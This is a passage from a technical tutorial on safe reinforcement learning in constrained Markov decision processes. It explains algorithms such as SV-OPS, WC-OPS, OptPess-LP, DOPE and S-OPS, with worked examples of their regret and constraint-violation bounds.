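| Episode | Half-width ξ | Probability of Work | Excess in this episode | Hard violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.724 | 0.079 | 143 |
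| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.656 | 0.024 | 480 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.635 | 0.008 | 1,540 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.628 | 0.002 | 4,880 |

Once p is below 1, the rule sets p(0.8 − ξ) = 0.5, so the expected cost exceeds the threshold by 0.8p − 0.5 = pξ, the half-width times the probability of observing Work again. The total violation over the run is therefore about the sum of ξ over all observations of Work, or 2 × 3.09 × √N, which is roughly 4,900 with N at about 631,000. The learner can exceed the threshold only by as much as its uncertainty, which shrinks each time it plays Work.

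The optimistic learner's regret is about −6,100, because it plays Work more often than the best allowed policy does. The learner that explored for 24,000 episodes and then committed had a regret of 20,600 and a violation of 2,400. At this run length, the optimistic learner has twice the violation but loses no reward relative to the best allowed policy. In much longer runs, its violation is also lower, because √T grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

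Optimism also solves the missing-margin problem, in which Idle and Work both have a cost of exactly 0.5. The optimistic estimate of Work's cost is below 0.5, so the learner plays Work in every episode, with no regret and no violation.

### What changing rewards add

OptCMDP chooses its policy from average past rewards, which can mislead it if the rewards change. Suppose two safe actions, A and B, earn 0 and 0.5 in the first episode. From then on, A earns 1 in even episodes and 0 in odd ones, while B earns 0 in even episodes and 1 in odd ones. A learner that always picks the action with the higher total so far picks B in episode 2, A in episode 3, B in episode 4, and so on. It earns nothing in these episodes, whereas always playing A would have earned 1 in half of them. Its regret is about T/2, even though it knows which policies are safe.

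Methods for changing rewards avoid this by shifting probability between actions in small steps. They are harder to use with bandit feedback, where the learner sees rewards and costs only along the path it takes. It cannot find out later what other actions would have earned in that episode, because the rewards may have changed by then. An earlier algorithm for changing rewards and fixed costs, by Qiu and colleagues (2020), required the whole reward function after each episode and bounded only soft violation. SV-OPS (Sublinear Violation Optimistic Policy Search), the first of the algorithms Stradi and colleagues propose, works with bandit feedback and bounds hard violation.

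### SV-OPS step by step

SV-OPS keeps a planned occupancy measure q̂, which at first is uniform. Stradi and colleagues work with losses, and here the loss ℓ of an action is 1 minus its reward. In each episode, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It plays the policy that belongs to q̂ and observes losses and costs along the path.
2. It estimates the loss of every state and action. For a pair on the path, the estimate is ℓ̂(s,a) = ℓ(s,a) / (u(s,a) + γ), and for all others it is 0. Here u(s,a) is the highest probability of visiting the pair under any plausible transition probabilities, and γ is a small constant.
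3. It updates its average costs ĉ, their half-widths ξ and the intervals for the transition probabilities.
4. It multiplies each q̂(s,a,s′) by exp(−η·ℓ̂(s,a)), which shifts weight away from actions with high losses. The constant η sets the size of the step.
5. It replaces the result with the closest occupancy measure that is consistent with the transition intervals and satisfies Σ q(s,a)·(ĉ(s,a) − ξ(s,a)) ≤ α for every constraint.

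The last two steps together are a form of online mirror descent. The algorithm measures closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Finding the closest point is a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently.

Dividing by u in step 2 corrects for how rarely the learner sees each action. Suppose it plays an action in a tenth of the episodes and always finds a loss of 1. In the three-action problem with δ = 0.01, γ is about 0.0014, so each observation counts as a loss of 1/0.1014 = 9.86. The estimate is 0 in all other episodes, so the average is 0.986. This small underestimate is deliberate, because it keeps the estimate for a very rare action from becoming huge and favours actions about which the learner knows little. With several states, the learner does not know the exact probability of a visit because it does not know the transitions,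 so it uses the upper bound u.

Suppose that after step 4 the policy plays Idle with probability 0.3, Work with 0.6 and Decoy with 0.1, and that the optimistic costs of these actions are 0, 0.75 and 0.95. The policy's optimistic cost is 0.545, which is too high. Step 5 therefore replaces it with the closest policy that passes the test, which plays Idle with probability 0.357, Work with 0.557 and Decoy with 0.087. This projection lowers the probabilities of the two costly actions, Decoy's by a slightly larger proportion.

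### Why regret stays sublinear

If the confidence intervals contain the true values, ĉ − ξ is never above the true mean cost, and the true transition probabilities are among the plausible ones. A safe policy therefore also meets the limit when its cost is computed with ĉ − ξ and the true transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the set in step 5 contains every safe policy in every episode. The set is then never empty if any safe policy exists, even one whose expected cost exactly equals the limit.

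Mirror descent keeps regret low against any fixed policy that stays in its set throughout. The set changes from episode to episode, but the best safe policy never drops out, so the guarantee covers it. The part of the regret due to mirror descent is at most about

H·ln(S²A)/η + η·S·A·T,

plus a smaller term. Large steps make the first part small and the second large. Stradi and colleagues set η = γ = √(H·ln(HSA/δ) / (TSA)), which makes both of order √(HSAT), up to logarithms. They then add the losses from not knowing the transitions and from the bias in the loss estimates, and obtain, with probability at least 1 − 10δ,

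Regret ≤ O(H·S·√(A·T·ln(TSA/δ))),

where O hides a constant factor. In this formula and the next, S counts a location once for every step at which the robot can be there, so ten locations and 20 steps make 200 states.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the cost estimates, because wider intervals only enlarge the set and so cannot exclude the best safe policy. The bound also does not contain a margin, unlike the bounds for learners that start from a known safe policy.

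### Why hard violation stays sublinear

The optimistic cost of a policy is below its true cost by at most two half-widths for each state and action it visits, because the average may be one half-width too low and the learner subtracts another. For a planned occupancy measure q̂ that passes the test,

true cost ≤ α + 2 Σ q̂(s,a)·ξ(s,a).

The nth visit to a state and action contributes about 1/√n to this excess, so N visits contribute about 2√N. The learner makes HT visits in all. The total excess is largest, of order √(HSAT), if the learner spreads these visits evenly over the SA pairs.

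The robot may also move differently from what the plan assumed, so the policy's real occupancy measure differs from q̂. The sum of these differences is of order H·S·√(AT), up to logarithms, which exceeds the contribution of the cost estimates by a factor of √(HS). With 200 states and 20 steps, this factor is about 63. Most of the bound is therefore due to learning how the robot moves, not what the collisions cost. With probability at least 1 − 8δ,

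Hard violation ≤ O(H·S·√(A·T·ln(TSAm/δ))),

where m is the number of constraints.

Stradi and colleagues use wider intervals than the three-action calculation above. With their formula, ξ is about 8.84/√N, and the rule plays Work in each of the first 868 episodes. The violation after a million episodes is about 13,900 instead of 4,900, although the rate is the same.

### WC-OPS and Slater's condition

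*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to the case where the learner does not know in advance whether costs change over time. An earlier algorithm for both fixed and changing costs had regret and violation of order √T/ρ² if costs were fixed, or T^(3/4) without Slater's condition. The new algorithm, WC-OPS, reaches √T for both regret and hard violation without that condition. SV-OPS had already done so for fixed costs, and WC-OPS also handles changing costs.

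WC-OPS differs from SV-OPS mainly in how it averages costs. It uses the plain average as long as the total violation after t episodes stays below a limit of order √t. If the violation exceeds this limit, the costs are unlikely to be fixed, so WC-OPS gives more weight to recent observations. When costs are fixed, the violation almost never exceeds the limit, so WC-OPS behaves much like SV-OPS.

The theorems for WC-OPS also state their constants. After T episodes with fixed costs, hard violation is at most

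18·H·S·√(2·A·T·ln(2mTSA/δ))

with probability at least 1 − 16δ. In the three-action problem with δ = 0.001, this comes to about 209,000 for a million episodes, even if S is only 1. A learner that played Work all the time would have a violation of 300,000, so at this length the theorem guarantees little, although the worked example suggests that the real figure is far lower. The regret bound has a factor of S² where SV-OPS has S.

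In a small synthetic experiment with fixed rewards and costs, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and clearly less constraint violation. This may be because OptCMDP always picks the best point in the optimistic set, usually on the set's edge, while WC-OPS uses mirror descent to move there in small steps.

### When the constraint itself changes

If the costs may change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved this in 2009 for a benchmark policy that has to stay within the limit only on average over all T episodes. For example, suppose the limit is 0.5, Idle always costs 0.5 and earns 0, and Work always earns 1. Work costs 1 in the first half of the run. In the second half it costs either 1 or 0, and the learner cannot tell in advance which.

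If the cost falls to 0, always playing Work respects the limit on average and earns T. A learner that played Work in only half of the first T/2 episodes earns at least T/4 less. If the cost stays at 1, each time this learner played Work, it exceeded the limit by 0.5. It cannot make up for this by playing Idle, which has no slack, so its violation is at least T/8. Playing Work more often in the first half lowers the possible regret but raises the possible violation, and no choice makes both sublinear.

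Researchers have since obtained guarantees in three ways. WC-OPS lowers the benchmark to a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward attainable without constraints. Here ρ is a margin by which some policy stays below the limit for every state and action it uses, in every episode, and costs are scaled so that no action exceeds the limit by more than 1. Playing that policy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and any other policy otherwise is always safe, because the first policy's slack covers any excess from the other. WC-OPS has regret of order √T against the best such mixture. Since ρ is at most 1, the benchmark is at most half the best unconstrained reward. The violation bound is also of order √T and holds without this margin, but for changing costs it covers only soft violation.

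A benchmark policy that has to satisfy the limit in every episode makes the problem easier in a different way. In the example, this benchmark can only play Idle, so a cautious learner has no regret. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) use this benchmark in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* and prove bounds of order √T on both regret and hard violation, without Slater's condition and even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily. Their setting is the linear CMDP, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features. The computing time does not depend on the number of states. The best earlier rate for linear CMDPs with changing rewards was T^(3/4), and it held for fixed cost distributions and only for soft violation. However, the learner must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, and a robot does not see them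 on a single delivery run. Yu and colleagues use a primal-dual method, which penalizes violation instead of restricting the learner to an optimistic set.

The remaining approach is to let the guarantee worsen with the amount of change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) does this for bandits. It measures change by C, the total distance between each episode's mean costs and one fixed set of costs, chosen to minimize this total. If the cost of Work rises from 0.8 to 1 for 1,000 of the million episodes, C is 200. When the learner sees the costs and losses of all actions after every episode, regret and hard violation are both of order √T + C, and the learner does not need to know C.

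With bandit feedback on the costs, the best policy could wrongly drop out of the optimistic set. Because the rewards keep changing, the learner may never settle on that policy's actions, and may therefore observe too little to correct a misleading cost estimate. To address this, the learner first explores by playing uniformly for about T^β episodes, with β chosen in advance, and then runs mirror descent on the optimistic set. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order T^β + C·T^(1−β), and hard violation is of order T^β + C if β is at least 1/2.

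With C = 200, T = 1,000,000 and all constants set to 1, β = 1/2 gives a regret bound of 201,000 and a violation bound of 1,200. With β = 2/3, the regret bound falls to 30,000 and the violation bound rises to 10,200. Longer exploration thus protects the learner's reward against changes in cost but causes more violation at the start.

### The objection to early violations

In the three-action run, the learner exceeds the limit in all one million episodes. As long as the intervals hold, the optimistic estimate is never above the true cost, so the rule never plays Work with a probability below 0.625. The excesses are largest at the start, and the first 1% of episodes account for about 10% of the total violation. In the first 106 episodes, the learner behaves as if there were no limit. A sublinear bound on the total violation allows this because it does not restrict how far any single episode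 may exceed the limit.

A designer can reduce the problem by giving the learner a stricter threshold than the real one, provided that some policy can meet it. With a threshold of 0.49 instead of 0.5 in the three-action problem, every episode after about the first 58,600 satisfies the real limit, and hard violation falls from 4,900 to about 580. Regret rises from −6,100 to about 6,500. In longer runs, regret per episode approaches 0.0125, so total regret grows linearly unless the designer chooses a smaller gap between the thresholds for a longer run. The first episodes remain as unsafe as before.

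Whether this is acceptable depends on what a violation does. In a simulator, it does no harm. An advertiser that overspends a little in its first auctions loses a limited amount of money, and a warehouse may accept some scraped shelving while its robot learns, if slow speeds keep the damage small. For an anaesthesia controller, the first patients would bear the largest excesses, and a low average over later patients would not help them. Stradi and colleagues say that, because of the violations in the first episodes, optimism alone is not enough for a learner that must be safe throughout. Their algorithm for that case, S-OPS, keeps the optimistic set but also requires a known safe policy.

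## Starting from a known safe policy: OptPess-LP and its successors

A learner that has to be safe from its first episode must begin with a policy already known to be safe. The cautious learners described so far used such a policy, or a small set of safe actions, to collect data in separate phases, and their regret was of order T^(2/3) or T^(3/4) in general. Liu and colleagues showed that a learner can have zero violation and regret of order √T. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, plays the known safe policy until it has enough data to certify others. It then explores and earns reward at the same time, playing only policies it has already certified as safe.

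### The OptPess-LP rule

The learner receives a policy π₀ and a guarantee that its expected cost is at most α − d. Before each episode, it goes through these steps:

1. It updates its average rewards, average costs and estimated transition probabilities. After n visits to a state and action at a given step, the half-width is ξ = √(ln(16S²AHT/δ)/n).
2. It adds (1 + HS)·ξ to each average cost. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected total of these raised costs, computed with the estimated transition probabilities.
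3. If the pessimistic cost of π₀ is α − d/2 or more, it plays π₀.
4. Otherwise, it solves the linear program for occupancy measures with optimistic rewards, allows only policies whose pessimistic cost is at most α, and plays the solution.

In step 2, one half-width covers the error in the average cost. The other HS half-widths cover the transitions, because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by up to ξ, and arriving in a different state changes the remaining cost by at most H. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic cost of every policy is at least its true cost in every episode. When this holds, any policy that passes the test in step 4 is safe. Since π₀ is safe by assumption, the learner then never violates the constraint.

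Step 3 is necessary because, as with C-UCRL, the linear program has no solution while the cost estimates are too high. The value α − d/2 is the midpoint between the guaranteed cost of π₀ and the threshold. The warehouse robot's known safe policy has 0.35 expected collisions and its threshold is 0.4, so the midpoint is 0.375. Once the pessimistic cost of π₀ is below the midpoint, π₀ passes the test with at least d/2 to spare, and policies close to it pass too.

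The learner doesn't need to know the cost of π₀ in advance, as long as π₀ has some margin. It can play π₀ until the average cost is at least three confidence-interval half-widths below the threshold, then take the average plus one half-width as the guaranteed cost. This takes on the order of log T/d² episodes, and the guaranteed margin is at least half the true one, so the order of the regret stays the same.

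### The best policy may fail the test

The optimism argument for OptCMDP requires the best safe policy π⋆ to be a candidate in every episode, which OptPess-LP cannot guarantee. The cost of π⋆ usually equals the allowance α, so its pessimistic cost is above α as long as any uncertainty remains. The program may therefore exclude π⋆ in every episode and pick a policy whose estimated reward is below R(π⋆).

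In the proof, Liu and colleagues dilute π⋆ with π₀ until the mixture passes, as in the calculation for the explore-first learner. Suppose the pessimistic cost of π⋆ exceeds its true cost by e. A mixture that plays π⋆ with probability γ and π₀ otherwise has a pessimistic cost of at most

γ(α + e) + (1 − γ)(α − d/2).

This equals α when γ = d/(d + 2e). In the warehouse, if π⋆ has a pessimistic cost of 0.45 instead of its true 0.4, then e = 0.05. With d = 0.05, γ is 1/3, and the mixture has a pessimistic cost of at most 0.45/3 + 2 × 0.375/3 = 0.4. When e falls to 0.005, γ rises to 0.83. The learner cannot compute this mixture because it does not know π⋆. But some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure, so the linear program always has a candidate that includes a share of π⋆.

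This mixture was enough to keep the explore-first learner's regret sublinear, because uniform exploration reduced the uncertainty about every action. OptPess-LP has no uniform exploration phase, so e shrinks only if the learner visits the states and actions that π⋆ uses.

A small example shows how the learner can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. The cost threshold is 0.5, and Idle has a known cost and reward of 0. Two other actions, Slow and Fast, both cost 0.5 and have known rewards of 0.6 and 1. The learner also knows the cost of Slow precisely, but its estimate for Fast is 0.5 with a half-width of 0.4, so the pessimistic cost of Fast is 0.9. If it mixes Fast with Idle, it can play Fast with probability at most 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, which earns 0.556, less than Slow's 0.6. It can't mix Fast with Slow, because any such mixture has a pessimistic cost above 0.5. The learner therefore plays Slow,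 learns nothing new about Fast, and makes the same choice in every later episode, losing 0.4 each time compared with playing Fast.

The remedy is to give the learner a bonus for trying actions it is unsure about, large enough to offset the pessimism. If the learner adds ξ/d = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the reward of Fast, the mixture of Fast and Idle has an optimistic reward of 0.556 × 1.8 = 1.0. The learner now prefers this mixture to Slow, observes the cost of Fast, and soon finds that it can play Fast more often.

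### How large the bonus has to be

In the general case, let U be the expected total of the half-widths along the path of π⋆. The pessimistic cost of π⋆ is above its true cost by at most e = 2(1 + HS)U, so the share of π⋆ in the mixture is at least

γ = d / (d + 4(1 + HS)U).

Liu and colleagues add (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/d)·ξ to each average reward. The part (1 + HS)·ξ covers errors in rewards and transitions, as it would without a constraint. The rest raises the optimistic reward of π⋆ to at least R(π⋆) + 4H(1 + HS)U/d. The mixture receives a share γ of this, which is

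(d·R(π⋆) + 4(1 + HS)U·H) / (d + 4(1 + HS)U).

This is a weighted average of R(π⋆) and H. No policy can earn more than H in an episode, so the average is at least R(π⋆). The policy the learner picks has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, so the usual optimism argument applies again.

The bonus is 1 + 4H/d times as large as in the unconstrained problem. For the robot, with two steps and d = 0.05, this factor is 161. The learner explores more when the margin is small, because pessimism then removes a larger share of π⋆ from the mixture.

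### Regret in three parts

Liu and colleagues split the regret into

- the loss in episodes where the learner plays π₀ because of step 3;
- in all other episodes, the true reward of π⋆ minus the optimistic reward of the chosen policy;
- in the same episodes, the optimistic reward of the chosen policy minus its true reward.

The mixture argument shows that the middle part is never positive.

Let K be the number of episodes in which the learner plays π₀. In each one, the pessimistic cost of π₀ is at least α − d/2 and its true cost is at most α − d, so the overestimates add up to at least K·d/2. They also add up to at most order H²√(S³AK) plus a term of order H⁴S³A, because the learner collects data on π₀ each time it plays it. Both bounds can hold only if K is at most of order H⁴S³A/min(d, d²). This bound on K depends on T only through logarithms, and each such episode loses at most H.

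The last part is the sum of all the reward bonuses the learner has relied on, and it grows as √T. A typical bonus is of order H²S/d times the half-width, and the half-widths along the learner's path add up to order H√(SAT). In total, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to logarithms,

Regret ≤ O( (H³/d)·√(S³AT) + H⁵S³A/min(d, d²) ).

### OptPess-LP in the three-action problem

In the three-action problem, the known safe policy is Idle. Its cost of 0 is given, so the learner can skip step 3. The other assumptions are the same as in the optimistic learner's run, with ξ = 3.09/√N after N observations of Work. No cost can exceed 1, so the pessimistic estimate of Work's cost is the smaller of 0.8 + ξ and 1. The learner plays Work with probability 0.5 divided by this estimate, and Idle otherwise.

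| Episode | Half-width ξ | Probability of Work | Expected cost | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.437 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.534 | 0.427 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.595 | 0.476 | 530 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.615 | 0.492 | 1,840 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.622 | 0.498 | 6,020 |

The expected cost approaches the threshold of 0.5 from below, and violation is zero. Regret is about 6,000, a quarter of the 24,600 incurred by the learner that explored inside the limit and then committed. The optimistic learner had a regret of −6,100 and a violation of 4,900. Its regret is nearly equal in size to this learner's and opposite in sign because both miss the correct probability of 0.625 by an amount proportional to ξ, one from above and the other from below.

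The constants in the proof are less favourable. In the formulas of Liu and colleagues, with the rewards for Work and Decoy unknown, the pessimistic cost includes two half-widths and the reward bonus is 18 half-widths. If the averages are again exact, the learner tries the worthless Decoy about 2,800 times because the bonus makes it look attractive, and it increases its use of Work more slowly. After a million episodes its regret is about 23,000, still with no violation.

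### DOPE and DOPE+

Liu and colleagues reported no experiments. In *DOPE* (2021), Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that its regret grew linearly for a very long time because the learner kept playing π₀.

One of their test problems shows why. It has three states, two actions and six steps per episode. Standing still costs 1, moving on costs 0, and the threshold is 3. The known safe policy has an expected cost of 0.6, so the midpoint is 1.8. The rule adds 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 half-widths to the cost of each step, or 114 per episode. Their sum must be below 1.2, so the half-width must be under 0.0105. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 234,000 visits at every step. Even a safe policy that always took the same path would need 234,000 episodes to pass, although its true cost is a fifth of the threshold.

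DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) changes two things. Its intervals for the transition probabilities depend on their variance. If p̂ is the estimated probability of a transition and L a logarithmic factor, the half-width after n visits is

√(4·p̂(1 − p̂)·L/n) + 14L/(3n).

For a transition that always or never happens, the first term is zero, so the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. All transitions in the three-state problem are like this. By the same calculation as above, the safe policy passes DOPE's test after about 6,000 episodes.

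DOPE is also optimistic about the transitions. In each episode, it chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities within the intervals, as OptCMDP does. A policy could then look safe only because the assumed transitions are too favourable. Bura and colleagues therefore add enough to each cost to cover the difference between the assumed and real transitions, so the chosen policy still satisfies the limit.

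The learner plays π₀ for a fixed number of episodes at the start, of order S²AH⁴/d², and does not return to it. With high probability, the program has a solution in every later episode. Regret is of order

(H³/d)·S·√(AT),

which is better than the bound for OptPess-LP by a factor of √S.

The √S improvement in the bound can be traced to the narrower intervals, although Bura and colleagues credit the improvement to double optimism. OptPess-LP allows an error of ξ for each of the S next states, or S·ξ in total. The variance-based half-widths add up to only about √S times 1/√n, because the probabilities must sum to one and so cannot all be large. Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm with its original intervals, so their experiments do not separate the effects of the two changes.

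In a simulation of media streaming, the learner had to keep a buffer from running empty while using a fast connection in at most half of the ten steps on average. By the end of the run, DOPE's regret had started to level off, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. Neither violated the constraint. DOPE's regret was somewhat lower when the safe policy's cost was closer to the threshold, even though this left a smaller margin. Such a policy may earn more reward during the initial phase. This is consistent with the bound, which counts each episode with π₀ as a loss of up to H regardless of the reward π₀ earns.

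DOPE+, the algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), keeps the structure of DOPE but uses smaller corrections to costs and rewards. This reduces the regret bound by a further factor of √H, to (H^2.5/d)·S·√(AT). If the safe policy has a margin of order H, the bound becomes H^1.5·S·√(AT). Even without a constraint, no learner can guarantee regret below order H^1.5·√(SAT), so the two bounds differ by only a factor of √S. In a test on the three-state problem with 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint.

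### When to play the safe policy: OPLB-SP

Before each episode, all three algorithms solve a linear program with at least S × A × H unknowns, or at least 80 million for a million states, four actions and 20 steps. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to linear CMDPs with F features, where the computing time need not depend on S.

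They first solve the problem for a linear bandit, with an algorithm called OPLB-SP. Here costs as well as rewards are linear in the action's feature vector x, each with its own unknown coefficients. The learner's uncertainty about an action is

w(x) = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all actions played so far. If every action has a feature of its own, Λ simply counts how often the learner has played each one, and w is 1/√(1 + n). With shared features, playing one action also reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. The uncertainty w(π) about a policy is the average of w(x) over the actions it may take, and a constant c_w turns it into a half-width c_w·w(π) for the policy's expected cost.

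The main design question is when to play π₀. If the learner plays it too rarely, its program has no solution. But the share of episodes that use π₀ must tend to zero, or regret is linear, as it is when exploring at a constant rate. Playing π₀ until the learner is sure about the policies it would like to use is a bad rule, because π₀ may provide no information about them. In the three-action problem, Idle provides no information about the cost of Work, so a learner following this rule would play Idle forever and lose 0.625 per episode.

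OPLB-SP plays π₀ only if the learner is unsure about π₀ itself:

- if c_w·w(π₀) > d/2, play π₀;
- otherwise, play the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most α.

The pessimistic cost of π₀ exceeds its true cost by at most two half-widths. Once the half-width is at most d/2, this excess is at most d, so π₀ passes the test and the program has a solution. Until then, each episode with π₀ reduces the uncertainty that caused the learner to play it.

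A standard result on linear bandits, the elliptical potential lemma, limits how often this can happen. It implies that the squared uncertainties w(x)² of the actions played over T episodes add up to at most order F·log T. In the simplest case, with one action, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like a logarithm. Each time the learner plays π₀ under this rule, the expected squared uncertainty is more than d²/(4c_w²). The number of such episodes is therefore at most of order

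F·c_w²·log(T/δ)/d².

Suppose the learner in the three-action problem knows only that Idle costs at most 0.25, which gives a margin of d = 0.25, and must estimate Idle's cost as it would any other action's. With the half-widths used above, it plays Idle until ξ is at most 0.125, which takes 612 episodes and adds 382 to the regret. Raising T from a million episodes to a billion increases the 612 only to 833, because the number depends on T through a logarithm. Reducing the margin has a much larger effect. With d = 0.025, the learner needs about 61,000 episodes.

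Earlier bandit algorithms avoided this phase by assuming a known safe action and using its feature vector directly. In a CMDP, the known safe policy may choose different actions in different states, so no single vector represents it. OPLB-SP's rule depends only on the uncertainty about the policy as a whole, so Kitamura and colleagues can use it in CMDPs.

### Large state spaces: OPSE-LCMDP

In a linear CMDP, the learner still needs a way to find a good policy that passes the pessimistic test without a linear program over all states. OPSE-LCMDP (Optimistic-Pessimistic Softmax Exploration for Linear CMDPs) reduces the search to a single number λ ≥ 0, the weight on safety. For a given λ, each action in a state gets the score

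optimistic future reward, including the enlarged bonus, − λ × pessimistic future cost,

and the policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/κ), where κ is a small constant. The learner computes these scores backwards from the last step. With λ = 0 the policy pursues only optimistic reward, and with a large λ it mainly avoids cost.

Before each episode, the learner tests the policy for the largest allowed weight λ. If that policy fails the pessimistic test, the learner plays π₀. If the policy for λ = 0 passes, it plays that one. Otherwise it searches by bisection. At each step it tests the policy for the weight in the middle of the remaining range, and keeps the lower half if the policy passes and the upper half if it fails. It then plays the policy at the upper end of the final range, which has passed the test.

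The random choice of actions matters because a learner that always took the highest-scoring action could switch abruptly from one action to another as λ changed, and its cost could jump from well above the threshold to well below it. With exponential weights, the cost changes continuously, though it may do so very fast. Kitamura and colleagues show that a change of ε in λ changes the estimated cost by at most order (TH)^H·ε. For a million episodes of 20 steps, (TH)^H is about 10¹⁴⁶. Each round of bisection halves the range, so about 500 rounds are enough to offset this factor. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs, by Ghosh and colleagues (2024), needed computation of order T^H and allowed violation of order √T.

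The learner does not check its uncertainty about π₀ directly. Kitamura and colleagues prove that once this uncertainty is small enough relative to d, the policy with the largest weight passes the test. The learner therefore plays π₀ only when it is still unsure about it, in at most order F³H⁴/d² episodes, up to logarithms. Total regret is of order

H²·√(F³T) + F³H⁴/d² + (H⁴/d)·√(F⁵T).

The first term is the regret bound of a standard algorithm for linear problems without constraints. The other two are the price of safety.

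The guarantee covers one constraint and a fixed starting state. With several constraints, λ would be a list of weights, and bisection would no longer work. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the rewards and costs and must learn only the transitions, though Kitamura and colleagues consider the extension to unknown rewards and costs straightforward.

### The bounds compared

A learner cannot lose more than H in an episode of H steps, so a regret bound is informative only once it is below HT. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes needed for the leading term of each bound to fall below HT, with all constants and logarithms set to 1, for a problem with S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, d = 2 and, in the linear case, F = 10.

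| Algorithm | Setting | Leading term of the regret bound | Episodes until it is below HT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Finite list of states | (H³/d)·√(S³AT) | 160 billion |
| DOPE | Finite list of states | (H³/d)·S·√(AT) | 1.6 billion |
| DOPE+ | Finite list of states | (H^2.5/d)·S·√(AT) | 80 million |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Linear, any number of states | (H⁴/d)·√(F⁵T) | 1.6 trillion |

The improvements from OptPess-LP to DOPE+ reduce the number of episodes by a factor of 2,000, but even 80 million episodes is more than most robots will ever run. These are worst-case bounds, and the simulations suggest that DOPE needs far fewer. OPSE-LCMDP has the weakest bound in this example because of its high powers of H and F, but its bound stays the same if the number of states rises from a hundred to a billion.

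All four leading terms are proportional to √T/d, so a learner with a margin of 0.05 has a bound 40 times as high as one with a margin of 2. Kitamura and colleagues note that every existing algorithm with zero violation has the factor 1/d, and in 2025 they did not know whether a better algorithm could remove it from the leading term.

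## Mixing in the safe policy: S-OPS, MA-OPS and the price of a small margin

S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, handles changing rewards with zero violation. OptPess-LP and its successors also have zero violation but need fixed reward distributions, and SV-OPS handles changing rewards but plays some unsafe policies. S-OPS picks policies as SV-OPS does, but in some episodes it plays the known safe policy instead.

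### The mixing rule

Mirror descent picks a policy, called the promising policy, whose optimistic cost is within the threshold. Its true cost may exceed the threshold, so the learner computes an upper bound w on it. For each state and action, the learner adds the half-width to the average cost, then multiplies the result by the highest probability with which the policy could visit that state and action under any plausible transition probabilities. The bound w is the sum of these products, capped at H because no episode can cost more.

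If w is at most α, the learner plays the promising policy. Otherwise it plays the known safe policy, whose expected cost is at most β = α − d, with probability

λ = (w − α) / (w − β),

and the promising policy with probability 1 − λ. It makes this draw once, at the start of the episode. With several constraints, it computes λ for each one that w exceeds and uses the largest.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, with α = 10, β = 6 and w = 18. Then λ = 8/12 = 2/3, and the expected cost is at most 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 18 = 10. A smaller λ would push this bound above the threshold.

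In the first episode the learner has no data, so w = 20 and λ = 10/14 = 0.71, but it still runs the promising policy with probability 0.29. In general this probability is d/(w − β), which is never below d/H. S-OPS can therefore run the promising policy in any episode, and each run narrows the intervals that keep w high. Unlike OptPess-LP, it needs no initial phase with the safe policy alone.

In the three-action problem, suppose the learner knows the rewards and its promising policy is the one the optimistic learner would play. After 1,000 episodes, with a half-width of 0.137, that policy plays Work with probability 0.754, and its pessimistic cost is 0.754 × 0.937 = 0.707. Idle has zero cost, so the learner follows the promising policy with probability 0.5/0.707 = 0.707 and plays Work with probability 0.534 overall. OptPess-LP gives the same probability, and the two rules agree in all other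 episodes too. Regret after a million episodes is therefore again about 6,000, with no violation.

### Safe before the draw

The guarantee applies to the mixture, before the learner draws a policy. In the example with w = 18, the learner follows the promising policy in a third of the episodes, where the expected cost may be as high as 18, far above the threshold. In the rest it follows the safe policy, with an expected cost of at most 6. If harm is proportional to cost, this is no worse than an expected cost of 10 in every episode. But with an anaesthesia controller, one patient in three could face much more risk than the others.

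Papers in this literature often average over the learner's own random choices. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) applies the limit to the policy's expected cost, whereas Amani and colleagues had required each action to satisfy it. The looser standard allows more reward. In the three-action problem, requiring each action to satisfy the limit rules out Work completely and lowers the best attainable reward from 0.625 to 0.

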